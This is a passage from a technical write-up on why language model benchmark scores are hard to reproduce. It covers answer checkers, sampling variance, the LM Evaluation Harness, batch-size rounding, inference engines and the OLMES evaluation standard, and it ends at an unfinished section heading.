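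In early 2025 Hugging Face released a new checker called Math-Verify and applied it to all 3,751 models submitted to that version of the leaderboard. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) lists failures of the old checker at every step:

| Step | Example | Result with the old checker |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | "Concluding he has 5 cars", with the 5 in a LaTeX box | No answer found |
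| Conversion | 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 | Read as 0 |
| Conversion | 100% | No answer found |
| Comparison | 1/3 and 0.333333 | Not equal |
| Comparison | k = 1 and 1 | Not equal |

Math-Verify counted 61 more problems as solved for the average model, a gain of 4.66 points. DeepSeek models' scores almost tripled because these models usually put the answer in a LaTeX box, which the old checker could not read. Qwen models' scores more than doubled. On the algebra and prealgebra problems, a few models gained nearly 90 points.

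The top 20 on MATH changed almost completely. Nvidia's AceMath models took the lead, followed by models derived from Qwen. In the overall ranking, where MATH was one of several benchmarks, the top four kept their positions, but many other models rose by 200 places or more.

A higher score does not prove that a checker is better, since a checker that accepted every answer would give the highest scores. But there is independent evidence in favor of the new checker. Hugging Face started investigating because its scores for Qwen models were far below those Qwen's developers reported, and the old software rejected the plainly correct answers in the examples above. Some of the new checker's choices are still open to dispute. A mathematics teacher might not accept 0.333333 for 1/3, and someone measuring how well a model follows instructions would count a missing closing sentence as an error, whereas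 Hugging Face wanted to measure mathematics.

### Seeds, temperature and small question sets

Sampling adds random variation, because the same model can answer the same question correctly in one run and incorrectly in the next. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured how much this matters for nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. These are not base models, since their developers had trained them further to reason at length. The questions came from the US mathematics competitions AIME 2024 (30 questions) and AMC 2023 (40 questions), and from MATH500, a 500-question subset of MATH. The researchers changed one thing at a time:

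| What changed | Range tested | Largest reported change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 20 runs per model | 15 points |
| Temperature | 0 to 1, with top_p at 0.9 | 15 points |
| top_p | 0 to 1, with temperature at 0.8 | 8 points |
| Hardware | Five computing clusters | 8 points |
| Test library | Two libraries, three seeds each | 4.5 points |

(In the text they describe the variation across seeds as a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points. That looks like a mislabelled range. In their final results, none of the standard deviations on AIME 2024 exceeds 8.9.)

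Much of this follows from the small number of questions. One question in 30 is worth 3.3 points. If a model had the same 28.7% chance on each of 30 questions, its score would have a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.287 \times 0.713}{30}} \approx 8.3 \text{ points}$$

R1-Distill-1.5B averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024, and its score varied by 4.8 points. That is less than the formula predicts, presumably because the model nearly always solves some questions and never solves others. On MATH500 its standard deviation was only 0.3 points, but over just three runs.

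Scores on larger benchmarks are more stable in other studies too. *Jais 3* (2026), which describes an Arabic-centred model family, reports three runs of every benchmark, and almost 90% of the results varied by less than one point. The least stable benchmark, with a mean standard deviation of 3.1 points, had 100 questions.

Greedy decoding (temperature 0) removes the deliberate randomness, but a tester who chooses it for reproducibility may report a lower score than the model can reach. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that higher temperatures gave better peak accuracy but less stable scores. Greedy decoding also doesn't guarantee identical text, because of the rounding differences described earlier. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that, in tests of AI agents with ten runs per setting, temperature 0 never reduced the variance between runs and sometimes increased it.

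The published scores that Hochlehnert and colleagues wanted to compare were produced with different settings. Some developers averaged 64 runs, while others reported only one. Temperatures ranged from 0 to 0.7, and length limits from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens. A low length limit also acts as a stopping rule because it cuts off long solutions before the answer.

Several reported improvements disappeared when the models were tested under common conditions. The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points from training R1-Distill-1.5B further with reinforcement learning. In the new test, three Open-RS models scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on AIME 2024, against 28.7% for the model they started from. Another such model, DeepScaleR, still showed a clear improvement, at 37.0%.

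Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds for benchmarks of this size. For R1-Distill-1.5B, averaging ten runs cuts the sampling uncertainty to about 1.5 points (4.8 divided by the square root of 10). Averaging more runs does not reduce the uncertainty from having only 30 questions.

They also recommend tuning the temperature and top_p for each model and then keeping them fixed across benchmarks. This compares every model at its best settings. But a developer who searches longer for good settings gets a higher score, and outsiders can't reproduce that score unless the developer publishes the settings.

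### Re-scoring published models in 2026

Xue, Rout and colleagues (2026), in *dQwen3.5*, chose the opposite policy and used the same decoding settings for every model. They study diffusion language models, which start with a row of blanks and fill them in over many steps, in any order, instead of writing from left to right. Before comparing their own models with four earlier ones, they checked their test code by re-scoring the earlier models and comparing the results with the developers' figures. HumanEval and MBPP are programming tests, and the versions marked with a plus sign use harder checks on the programs. The table shows the new score minus the published one, in percentage points:

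| | LLaDA-8B | Dream-7B | Dream-Coder-7B | CoDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.0 | +2.0 | −0.2 | |
| GSM8K | +1.0 | −2.3 | +1.1 | |
| HumanEval | −1.9 | −13.4 | −0.7 | −4.3 |
| HumanEval+ | | | −2.5 | −3.7 |
| MBPP | +0.6 | −0.8 | −13.5 | −1.4 |
| MBPP+ | | | +3.5 | −5.0 |

Half of the 18 gaps between the new and published scores are smaller than about two points. Xue and colleagues take this as support for their code, which seems reasonable since other people trained the models and tested them with other software. But 12 of the new scores are lower than the published ones and five are higher. CoDA, the only small model, with two billion parameters, scored lower on all four tests.

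The two large gaps have identifiable causes. Dream-7B's developers sampled their HumanEval answers at a temperature above zero, turned off the stop strings, and cleaned up the programs with a separate tool. Xue and colleagues used greedy decoding and scored 44.5% against the developers' 57.9%, a difference of 22 problems out of 164. On MBPP, Dream-Coder-7B's developers gave the model no solved examples, while Xue and colleagues gave it three. The developers also used a 378-problem version of the test instead of the 500-problem one, so part of that gap comes from different questions, not from decoding.

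Changing only the prompt also changed scores, especially for small models. The standard MBPP prompt puts special markers around each program. When Xue and colleagues replaced them with ordinary Python code blocks, the score of their model with about 0.8 billion parameters rose from 23.2% to 29.4%. Scores for the models with 7 to 9 billion parameters changed by no more than two points.

Gaps of two points are small compared with the DROP and GSM8K failures, but they can still change which model ranks first. Xue and colleagues report that their largest model, trained on 50 billion tokens, beat the three older models of similar size on four of seven benchmarks. On GSM8K it scored 74.98% and Dream-7B scored 74.91%, a difference of one question. Dream-7B's developers had published a score of 77.2%, which would have put it ahead.

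## The LM Evaluation Harness: what a shared test library fixes and what it leaves open

In the cases so far, different groups tested the same model with different code. EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness is meant to give everyone the same code. Its maintainers, Biderman and colleagues, write that each team adopting a benchmark usually writes its own version, and details get lost as in a game of telephone. Even simple benchmarks have quirks that a new version can miss. For example, three of HumanEval's 164 problems lack the example tests that all the others include. The maintainers let users choose which benchmarks to run, but provide a default setup for each one in the library.

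### Task files and model adapters

The maintainers call each benchmark a task and usually define it in a short text file. The file contains the name of the dataset, the part of it that holds the test questions, and a template that turns each question into a prompt. It also lists the candidate answers, the metrics and a version number. It can set the number of solved examples in the prompt. For generative tests, it can add a stopping rule and filters that extract an answer from the model's text.

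Changing one or two lines of the file produces a different test. Biderman and colleagues compared three versions:

| | Cloze | Letters | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Question only | Question and lettered options | Question and lettered options |
| Candidate answers | Text of each option | A, B, C, D | Text of each option |

Before version 0.4.0, the harness used the hybrid rule for MMLU. This confirms a harness developer's statement in the 2023 forum thread that the old code scored the answer's text without its letter.

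When a run starts, the harness fills in the template for every question and sends the resulting requests to a model adapter, the code that connects the harness to a particular way of running models. A request can be for the probability of an answer after a prompt (log-likelihood), the probability of a whole document (rolling log-likelihood), or new text (generation). Scoring answer letters takes less computation than scoring full answers, because one pass through the model gives the probabilities of A, B, C and D together, while four longer answers can take four passes.

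Adapters receive ordinary text and do their own tokenizing, so the same task file works for models with different tokenizers. The adapter tokenizes the prompt and the answer separately and then joins them, which can cause a problem with spaces. Many tokenizers attach a space to the word after it, so if the prompt ends with "Answer:" and a space, the answer's first word loses its usual space and the model receives a token sequence that was rare in its training text. The harness therefore moves any space at the end of the prompt to the start of the answer.

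Rolling requests matter for pretraining experiments because they measure the loss on held-out text. The harness cuts each long document into non-overlapping pieces that fit the model's context window, the longest text it can process at once. With a window of 2,048 tokens, a document of 4,500 tokens becomes three pieces, and the model has to predict the beginning of each piece with nothing before it. A model with a window of 8,192 tokens has to predict without earlier text only once, which lowers its average loss. Overlapping the pieces would reduce this advantage, but moving forward half a window at a time takes about twice the computation. Biderman and colleagues chose not to overlap them.

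### Rerunning a published score

Suppose a paper reports a score on ARC-Challenge, a set of 1,172 school science questions, with no solved examples in the prompt. Using the options in the LM Evaluation Harness' *CLI Reference*, a reader could repeat the test with one command:

```
lm-eval run --model hf \
  --model_args pretrained=ORG/MODEL,revision=COMMIT \
  --tasks arc_challenge --num_fewshot 0 \
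  --batch_size 1 --seed 0,1234,1234,1234 \
  --output_path results --log_samples
```

The reader needs the following details from the paper:

| Detail | Why the rerun needs it |
|---|---|
| Task name and version | The maintainers may have changed the prompt under the same name |
| Release or commit of the harness | Changes outside the task file can also affect scores |
| Model revision | The default name, "main", refers to whatever the developers uploaded last |
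| Full command | Settings typed here can override the task file |
| Software and GPU that ran the model | Rounding and built-in settings differ |

A task name alone can be ambiguous. Typing "hellaswag@cloze" instead of "hellaswag" changes the prompt format for HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, without changing the task file. Users can also override the file's temperature or stop strings in the command.

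The harness records most of these details automatically. According to the source code in the LM Evaluation Harness' *Entry Points*, the results file includes the model arguments, batch sizes, device, seeds, date, code commit, software environment and tokenizer. A group that publishes this file has documented much of its setup. The `--log_samples` option also saves every prompt and output, so others can check or re-score the answers without running the model. The harness saves these samples by default when called from Python, but not when run from the command line.

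The harness does less to keep the question set the same. The ARC and MMLU task files that Biderman and colleagues print name a dataset but not its revision. If the dataset's owner corrected a question, the same task file would load a different test. Dataset addresses can also change. The version 0.4.12 notes for *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness* (Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2026) list new or corrected addresses for two datasets.

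### Who decides the default prompt

The maintainers choose each default by an order of priority:

1. If people who train language models widely agree on a procedure, use theirs.
2. If not, follow the official code, provided it is clear.
3. If there is none, use whatever most testers have agreed on.
4. If testers disagree too, pick one of the common versions, preferably from a paper about training a model.

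The maintainers give two reasons besides those from the MMLU discussion (trainers' fixed habits and their unreleased models). They argue that trainers have the most influence over other users, who will copy them anyway, and that trainers learn early how best to test new models because they get access first.

The arguments about influence and access are good reasons to agree on one procedure, but they would apply equally well to a poor one. The approach has worked for MMLU, where trainers mostly agree and where the HELM team's scores for open-weight models came close to the developers' own. It works less well when trainers don't publish their procedure. Biderman and colleagues believe the Llama and Mistral developers tested ARC with lettered options, but they found no documentation of this and had to infer it by matching scores.

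The argument that trainers know best can be checked against results. Biderman and colleagues tested five base models on ARC-Challenge without solved examples:

| Model | Cloze | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 38.0% | 26.6% |
| Falcon-7B | 40.2% | 25.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 43.5% | 42.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.1% | 72.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 56.7% | 81.3% |

The two strongest models score far higher with the letter format, so their developers had good reason to use it. But GPT-NeoX-20B and Falcon-7B score close to the 25% expected from guessing in that format. Biderman and colleagues, some of whom built GPT-NeoX-20B, write that if the letter format had been standard at the time, they might have blamed their training data and wasted many hours of work and GPU time looking for a fault that didn't exist.

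For small models, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, tested the choice more systematically. They used 26 models with two billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens of Norwegian, Finnish, French or Spanish, and tested them repeatedly during training. A good test setup, in their view, meets three conditions:

- Scores rise as training continues.
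- The best model scores well above chance, relative to the noise in the scores.
- The ranking of the models stays stable from one checkpoint to the next.

By these criteria, cloze prompts worked better for the small models, while lettered options became more competitive for models with at least seven billion parameters. Several prompts and five solved examples helped at both sizes. The comparison of cloze and lettered prompts covers only Norwegian and Finnish, because the French and Spanish benchmarks do not include both versions. The criteria measure how steady a score is, not whether it predicts what a larger model would do.

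Qian and colleagues show how much the choice can matter. They scored six Norwegian models, which differ only in their training data, in two ways on NorEval, a Norwegian benchmark that is also available in the harness. One setup used cloze prompts and plain accuracy, and the other used answer letters and the probability of the correct answer. The setups also differed in how they corrected for answer length and combined the tasks. The two rankings had a Kendall's τ of −0.6, so 12 of the 15 pairs of models changed order. The model trained on the web corpus MADLAD-400 came first in one ranking and last in the other, so the choice of setup would have decided whether a team using these scores picked that corpus.

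A group that trains small models should therefore copy the procedures of other small-model trainers, not those of the labs with the strongest models. OLMES, the written standard described in the next section, instead tests each model both ways.

### What the error bar covers

The harness prints a standard error with each score, which Biderman and colleagues describe as a bootstrap estimate. For ARC-Challenge, the software draws 1,172 answers at random, allowing repeats, from the 1,172 it has marked right or wrong, and calculates their accuracy. By default it does this 100,000 times, and the standard deviation of the results is the standard error. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score.

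For a plain accuracy score, a formula gives nearly the same answer. Llama-2-7B's 43.5% has a margin of

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.435 \times 0.565}{1172}} \approx 0.0284$$

or 2.84 points, exactly the figure that Biderman and colleagues report.

The formula doesn't quite work for MMLU. It gives 0.81 points for Mistral-7B's score of 58.6%, but the reported figure is 0.77, probably because MMLU has a fixed set of subjects. The formula treats all 14,042 questions as one random sample, while a calculation that keeps the subjects fixed excludes the differences between easy and hard subjects. This also explains why the formula matches the reported 0.71 for GPT-NeoX-20B, which scored near chance in nearly every subject. The harness's maintainers had to fix this calculation too. According to EleutherAI's notes for version 0.4.2, earlier releases reported standard errors that were much too large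 for groups of tasks such as MMLU.

When two models answer the same questions, the error bars on their separate scores are a poor guide to which is better. Llama-2-7B leads Falcon-7B by 3.3 points on ARC-Challenge with cloze prompts. If the two scores came from separate sets of questions, the margin of error on the difference would be about 4.0 points, so the lead could be due to chance. Because both models answered the same questions, only those that exactly one model got right affect the difference. If those made up 20% of the test (an invented figure), the margin would shrink to about 2.6 points and the lead would be statistically significant. This calculation requires each model's answers to individual questions, which is another reason to save the samples.

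The standard error estimates how much the score would change with other questions of the same kind. It doesn't account for the choice of prompt, which changed Falcon-7B's score by 14.3 points, about five times its margin. It also doesn't account for variation from sampling text or from training with different seeds.

### Harness versions and batch sizes

Even with the same task and model, different releases of the harness can give different scores. Thellmann, Fromm and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Multilingual LLM Evaluation for European Languages*, tested Mistral-7B on a French translation of ARC-Challenge with several releases and batch sizes. (In testing, the batch size is the number of prompts the model processes at once.) Converted from percentages, the numbers of correct answers out of 1,172 were:

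| Harness version | Batch size | Plain log-likelihood | Corrected for answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4.1 | 30 | 472 | 546 |
| 0.4.1 | 32 | 471 | 546 |
| 0.4.1 | 60 | 472 | 545 |
| 0.4.3 | 30 | 472 | 545 |
| 0.4.3 | 32 | 471 | 544 |
| 0.4.3 | 60 | 472 | 546 |

(For version 0.4.3 with a batch size of 30, the corrected score in their text is one question lower than in their table.) The differences are only one or two questions, far less than the margin of almost three points. They don't matter when comparing models, but they do prevent an exact match.

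Thellmann and colleagues found two reasons why versions 0.4.1 and 0.4.3 gave different scores. Version 0.4.3 sorted the questions into batches in a different order, and when they restored the old order, the scores matched version 0.4.1 exactly. The new version also interpreted some text in the task files differently and removed line breaks at the end, which slightly changed the MMLU scores. From reading the code, they also suspected, but did not confirm, that the solved examples in a prompt might depend on which other tasks run at the same time. They argue that, apart from padding, the text a model receives should never depend on the batch size, the number of GPUs or the other tasks in the run.

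Generative tests can be much more sensitive to batch size. In the forum thread *drop score unreproducable in local server*, a user trying to match the Open LLM Leaderboard reported an F1 score on DROP of 0.206 with a batch size of 2 and 0.1464 with a batch size of 8. A Hugging Face employee replied that the leaderboard always used a batch size of 1, which its instructions had not mentioned, and that the team knew batch size affected generative scores.

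Nobody in the thread traced the cause. Rounding alone probably doesn't explain a 29% drop, since random changes should improve about as many answers as they spoil. Padding is a more plausible cause. Prompts in a batch have different lengths, so the software fills the shorter ones with dummy tokens and tells the model to ignore them. If it does this incorrectly, the model reads a different prompt. Larger batches usually need more padding, so such an error would probably affect them more. DROP's faulty stop string and number conversion could then have turned small changes in the text into large drops in score.

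### Why batch size affects rounding

Batch size can change the result even when the software handles padding correctly. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains that the cause is the rounding described earlier, which makes a sum depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1230, 4, 4 and 4. The exact sum is 1242. Adding the 4s to 1230 one at a time gives 1230, because each result rounds back to 1230, but adding the 4s together first gives 1240.

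| Method | Steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One processor core adds from left to right | 1230 + 4 = 1234, rounded to 1230, and the same twice more | 1230 |
| Two cores each add a pair | 1230 + 4 is rounded to 1230, and 4 + 4 = 8. Then 1230 + 8 = 1238, rounded to 1240 | 1240 |

With a large batch, the software can give each of a GPU's many cores complete sums to compute. A small batch has too few sums to keep every core busy, so the software splits each sum among several cores, which changes the order of the additions.

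Users of a shared server get varying answers to the same prompt because the server processes it together with other people's prompts, and the size of that batch depends on how busy the server is. Many people blame GPU cores finishing in an unpredictable order, but the software running a language model almost always gives identical results when it repeats the same computation. When Thinking Machines, an AI company, multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical to the last bit.

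To measure the effect, Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, at temperature 0. The 1,000 answers included 80 different versions, all identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City", and more differences followed. Differences can't build up this way in a log-likelihood test, because the model generates no text. Rounding can change an answer only if two options have almost the same score, which fits the one or two questions in the French ARC results.

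The company's fix makes the software split every sum the same way for all batch sizes. With this change, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the software was slower. A test with 1,000 short answers from an eight-billion-parameter model took 26 seconds with the normal software and 42 seconds with the best version of the fix. The fix also doesn't guarantee the same result on a different GPU or with a different software version, whereas OPEN-1B's training code does give matching results on other hardware.

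Someone who runs the harness alone can more easily use the same batch size every time. The default of 1 also avoids padding but is slow. The "auto" setting looks for a batch size that fits in memory, so the size may differ between GPUs. The harness records the sizes it used, so someone repeating the run can set them by hand.

### The software that runs the model

The harness adapters can run the same model through different inference engines, programs that load a model and calculate its output. Hugging Face's transformers library is the usual reference, while vLLM and similar programs are faster. The developers of the Salamandra models avoided vLLM after reading the harness maintainers' warning about score variations. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) confirms that using vLLM, changing the versions of other libraries and splitting a model across GPUs all changed the scores. Some differences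 were below one or two percent, but others were significant. *Quantization Effects on Bangla Language Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that scores on a few benchmarks varied by less than 0.3% when log-likelihood tests were rerun in the harness with fixed seeds and the same hardware.

Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, isolated the effect of the inference engine by testing five models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on the same GPU, at temperature 0 and with a batch size of 1. They compared five engines against the transformers library. On GSM8K, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored between 78.2% and 78.5% with transformers, llama.cpp, SGLang and vLLM, but 73.5% with LMDeploy and 61.9% with Ollama. For Qwen3 4B, all six scores were within 0.4 points of one another.

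Rounding is probably not the main cause of the largest gap. Pape and colleagues attribute the differences partly to numerical drift and partly to default settings that users can correct. On another benchmark, Ollama's answers for the DeepSeek model were on average over 9,000 tokens shorter than the reference answers, which looks more like the effect of a different setting than of accumulated small errors. Changing the engine seldom changed the order of the models, because most of their scores were far apart. But on GPQA, a science test on which Qwen3 4B and the DeepSeek model scored 2.5 points apart, one engine reversed their order.

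Pape and colleagues also searched 35,000 machine-learning papers and found that authors rarely name the engine they used. A paper that reports only "LM Evaluation Harness, version 0.4.12" doesn't identify the engine either, because that version works with many engines.

### HELM, lighteval and the harness in 2026

Stanford's HELM, another shared library, prescribes the benchmarks as well as the procedure, which suits a public ranking where every model should be tested the same way. The LM Evaluation Harness is more useful to a researcher who wants to add a benchmark or change one line of a prompt. Hugging Face's lighteval is closer to the harness in this respect. The team that ran the Open LLM Leaderboard maintains lighteval, which Hugging Face describes as fast, with many current benchmarks. Tasks with the same name can differ between libraries, as the three MMLU implementations did, so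 scores from two libraries need the same checks as scores from two labs.

EleutherAI released version 0.4.12 of the harness in May 2026, with several new benchmarks and four new adapters, including one for NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM engine. EleutherAI still classes the package as alpha software (*lm-eval 0.4.12*, 2026). In December 2025, the maintainers reorganized the commands, though the old form still works. They also stopped installing the transformers library by default, so users now install the engine they want separately.

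The same release corrected faults in several tasks, which shows why the version number matters. Sutawika and colleagues list these among others:

| Benchmark | Fault before the correction |
|---|---|
| GPQA | A cleaning step damaged answers that contained brackets |
| RACE, a reading test | The prompt kept a marker for a blank but dropped the question |
| MMLU-Pro | In chat format, answers to the solved examples appeared in the user's part of the conversation |

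The notes don't give the effect on scores. Anyone reproducing an older RACE score therefore has to install the older release and accept its faulty prompt. Anyone comparing new models on RACE should use the corrected version and re-score the older models too. An earlier release, version 0.4.10, corrected a one-token error in the maximum text length with vLLM, according to EleutherAI.

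## OLMES: a written standard for testing base models

The maintainers of the LM Evaluation Harness mostly take their default prompts from the people who train models. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), the nonprofit that develops the OLMo models, thought that a default also needs a published reason, because other groups tend not to adopt unexplained choices. *OLMES*, the Open Language Model Evaluation Standard (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), specifies every evaluation choice for ten multiple-choice benchmarks and gives a reason for each.

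### Five published scores for one model

Gu and colleagues began by collecting the scores that different sources had published for the same models on ARC-Challenge, the harder part of the ARC school science questions. For Llama 2 13B they found five:

| Source | Score | Solved examples | Formulation | Length correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 59.4% | 25 | Cloze | Per character |
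| Llama 2 paper | 49.4% | 0 | Cloze | Per character |
| Mistral 7B paper | 48.8% | 0 | Apparently cloze | Unclear |
| Falcon paper | 49.4% | 0 | Cloze | Apparently per character |
| Llama 3 model card | 67.6% | 25 | Letters | None |

(The Falcon paper has the same figures as the Llama 2 paper for both the 7B and the 13B model, so its authors may simply have copied them.)

Llama 3 8B beats Llama 2 13B by less than one point on the leaderboard (60.2% to 59.4%) but by 11 points on Meta's model card (78.6% to 67.6%). Both sources label the test "25-shot ARC-Challenge", so the benchmark's name and the number of examples are not enough to identify the test. Mistral AI's paper reported 55.5% for Mistral-7B, while the same model scores 78.6% under OLMES, where it can answer by letter.

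### One question in two formulations

One ARC-Easy question asks what Earth's core mainly consists of and offers basalt, iron, magma and quartz as options. With a cloze prompt, the model only has to score "iron" highest as a continuation. With lettered options, it also has to connect iron with the letter B, which a weak base model may fail to do even if it knows the fact.

OpenAI's researchers introduced the cloze version for GPT-3 because it drew much better answers out of the model. GPT-NeoX-20B's 46-point gap between the two, mentioned earlier, also comes from ARC-Easy. Gu and colleagues tested 15 base models both ways, with five solved examples in the prompt. These are eight of them:

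| Model | ARC-Easy, cloze | ARC-Easy, letters | MMLU, cloze | MMLU, letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 63.4 | 24.0 | 31.1 | 26.5 |
| OLMo-1B | 68.3 | 25.4 | 33.4 | 26.6 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 69.5 | 24.3 | 33.6 | 26.2 |
| StableLM2-1.6B | 75.3 | 69.6 | 37.1 | 40.4 |
| Falcon-7B | 80.6 | 25.3 | 42.1 | 28.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 84.0 | 70.6 | 44.4 | 46.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 86.6 | 92.4 | 51.1 | 66.6 |
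| Llama-3-70B | 89.6 | 97.7 | 60.7 | 79.8 |

By letter, Pythia-1B and Falcon-7B look equally ignorant on ARC-Easy. By cloze they are 17 points apart.

Whether a model can answer by letter depends on the amount and kind of training as well as on size. StableLM2-1.6B can do it, for example, while the larger Falcon-7B cannot. Gu and colleagues followed OLMo-7B-0424 through its training and found that its letter score on MMLU stayed at chance until about 400 billion tokens, while its cloze score was already rising. Later the cloze score leveled off and the letter score passed it. The one-billion-parameter models in *DataDecide* trained on 100 billion tokens, so similar experiments may well end before the letter format becomes useful.

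The cloze formulation is misleading for strong models. Llama-3-70B gets 93.7% of ARC-Challenge right by letter and 69.0% by cloze, so its error rate is almost five times as high when the options aren't in the prompt. Some questions, such as those with "none of the above" as an option, make no sense in cloze form. HellaSwag and WinoGrande are the exceptions among the ten benchmarks, because their cloze versions only test whether a model can pick the natural continuation of a text, which is what pretraining teaches. Llama-3-70B does slightly better on both by cloze. But Qwen2.5-72B, the strongest of the 40 models in a longer list, did better by letter on all ten.

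### Four ways to correct for answer length

Cloze scoring needs a rule for comparing answers of different lengths. Let *q* be the prompt with the question, *a* an answer, and *u* the bare word "Answer:" with no question before it. Gu and colleagues compare four rules:

$$\text{none: } \ln P(a \mid q) \qquad \text{per token: } \frac{\ln P(a \mid q)}{\text{tokens in } a} \qquad \text{per character: } \frac{\ln P(a \mid q)}{\text{characters in } a}$$

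$$\text{pointwise mutual information (PMI): } \ln \frac{P(a \mid q)}{P(a \mid u)} = \ln P(a \mid q) - \ln P(a \mid u)$$

The last rule measures how much the question raises the probability of the answer, so it doesn't penalize an answer for being an unusual phrase. It takes extra computation because the model also has to score each answer without the question.

Suppose the question is "What keeps a whale warm in cold water?" and a model assigns these invented log-probabilities. (The character counts include the space before the answer.)

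| Answer | Tokens | Characters | None | Per token | Per character | ln P(a given u) | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fur | 1 | 4 | −3.0 | −3.00 | −0.75 | −7.0 | 4.0 |
| the sun on its back | 5 | 20 | −6.0 | −1.20 | −0.30 | −15.0 | 9.0 |
| swimming continuously | 2 | 22 | −5.0 | −2.50 | −0.23 | −12.0 | 7.0 |
| a layer of blubber | 5 | 19 | −7.0 | −1.40 | −0.37 | −19.0 | 12.0 |

The highest value in each column marks the chosen answer, and the four rules choose four different answers, which is more disagreement than real models show. Without a correction, the model picks "fur", the shortest answer. The per-token rule picks "the sun on its back", a string of short common words, and the per-character rule picks "swimming continuously", where two tokens cover 22 characters. Only PMI picks the correct answer, the blubber, because the question makes that phrase about 160,000 times more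 probable than it is without the question.

The next table shows how often each rule gave the highest accuracy among the 15 models, which rule Gu and colleagues then fixed for the benchmark, and how many points the average model loses compared with its own best rule:

| Benchmark | None | Per character | Per token | PMI | Rule in OLMES | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0 | 5 | 0 | 10 | PMI | 0.2 |
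| ARC-Easy | 1 | 13 | 1 | 0 | Per character | 0.1 |
| BoolQ | 7 | 7 | 0 | 1 | None | 1.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1 | 5 | 1 | 8 | PMI | 0.6 |
| HellaSwag | 0 | 15 | 0 | 0 | Per character | 0.0 |
| MMLU | 0 | 7 | 0 | 8 | Per character | 0.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 | PMI | 0.0 |
| PIQA | 1 | 7 | 7 | 0 | Per character | 0.2 |
| Social IQA | 0 | 13 | 1 | 1 | Per character | 0.1 |

The rule makes no difference on WinoGrande. The software puts each option into the sentence ("The garage is small", "The backyard is small") and compares the probability of the ending "is small" in each case, so there is no difference in length to correct.

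A single rule for all ten benchmarks would have lowered accuracy far more. On OpenBookQA, the 15 models average 54.1% with PMI, 42.5% per character and 33.0% without a correction. On PIQA, PMI is the worst rule, with 64.1% against 77.6% per character. Gu and colleagues measured the accuracy losses on the same 15 models they had used to choose the rules, so a new model might lose a little more, but choosing from only four rules left little room to overfit.

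OLMES does not always use the rule with the most wins. On MMLU it uses the per-character rule instead of PMI, which was only slightly better and took more computation. On BoolQ, the per-character rule raised some weak models' scores by up to 4.7 points, but the gain was an artifact of answer length. Dividing a negative score by the number of characters favors "yes" over the shorter "no".

The LM Evaluation Harness also offers these corrections, but its length-corrected accuracy divides by bytes, as Biderman and colleagues describe it, while OLMES divides by characters. The two counts match for plain English but differ for accented letters, which take two bytes each, so this small difference could affect a reproduction. Biderman and colleagues prefer bytes to tokens because the result doesn't depend on the tokenizer. Gu and colleagues don't find that persuasive, since the rule only has to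 rank four answers from one model with one tokenizer.

### The complete recipe

| Choice | OLMES |
|---|---|
| Questions | The test set if its answers are public, otherwise the validation set |
| Number of questions | A random 1,000 (with a fixed seed) if the set has more than 1,500. MMLU is an exception and keeps all 14,042 |
| Prompt | "Question:" before the question and "Answer:" after it. PIQA has "Goal:" instead of "Question:" |
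| Instructions | None, except MMLU's original opening line |
| Answer options | One per line, each with a space, a letter and a full stop before it |
| Solved examples | Five, picked by hand from the training set, with a blank line between them |
| Length correction | The rule in the table above, for cloze only |
| Formulation | Test both and keep the higher score on each benchmark |
| MMLU average | Over the 57 subjects |
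| Maximum length | 2,048 tokens, including the answer |
| Model settings | The default numerical precision, and a start-of-text marker if the model needs one |

OLMES gives HellaSwag and WinoGrande their own prompt wording. When the model answers by letter, the HellaSwag prompt includes "Choose the best continuation:" and the WinoGrande prompt includes "Fill in the blank:". In the cloze format, the prompts have no labels, so that the test stays close to ordinary text.

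OLMES puts a space before each option letter because many tokenizers attach a space to whatever follows it. With the space, the letter in the list of options is the same token the model must produce after "Answer:".

To choose the solved examples, Gu and colleagues read each training set ten questions at a time. They skipped ambiguous or inappropriate questions, looked for a variety of topics, and ordered the examples so that the correct answer letters were roughly balanced. Five examples seem to be enough, since Llama 2 13B gets 67.3% on ARC-Challenge with them and Meta reported 67.6% with 25.

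Using a sample of 1,000 questions saves computation but makes scores less precise. A HellaSwag score of 80% has a standard error of about 1.3 points on 1,000 questions and 0.4 on the full set of 10,042. Gu and colleagues argue that the extra precision isn't worth the computation because other things, such as the wording of the prompt, affect the score more. That is reasonable for comparing finished models whose scores are many points apart, but less so for comparing two small runs that differ in one ingredient of the training data.

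OLMES does not fix the batch size or the GPU, so, as Gu and colleagues acknowledge, rounding can still change which answer scores highest when two are close. OLMES and the harness also average MMLU scores differently. The harness averages over questions, which Biderman and colleagues consider correct. For the 15 models, the choice of average changes the OLMES score by up to 1.6 points.

### Does keeping the better score flatter a model?

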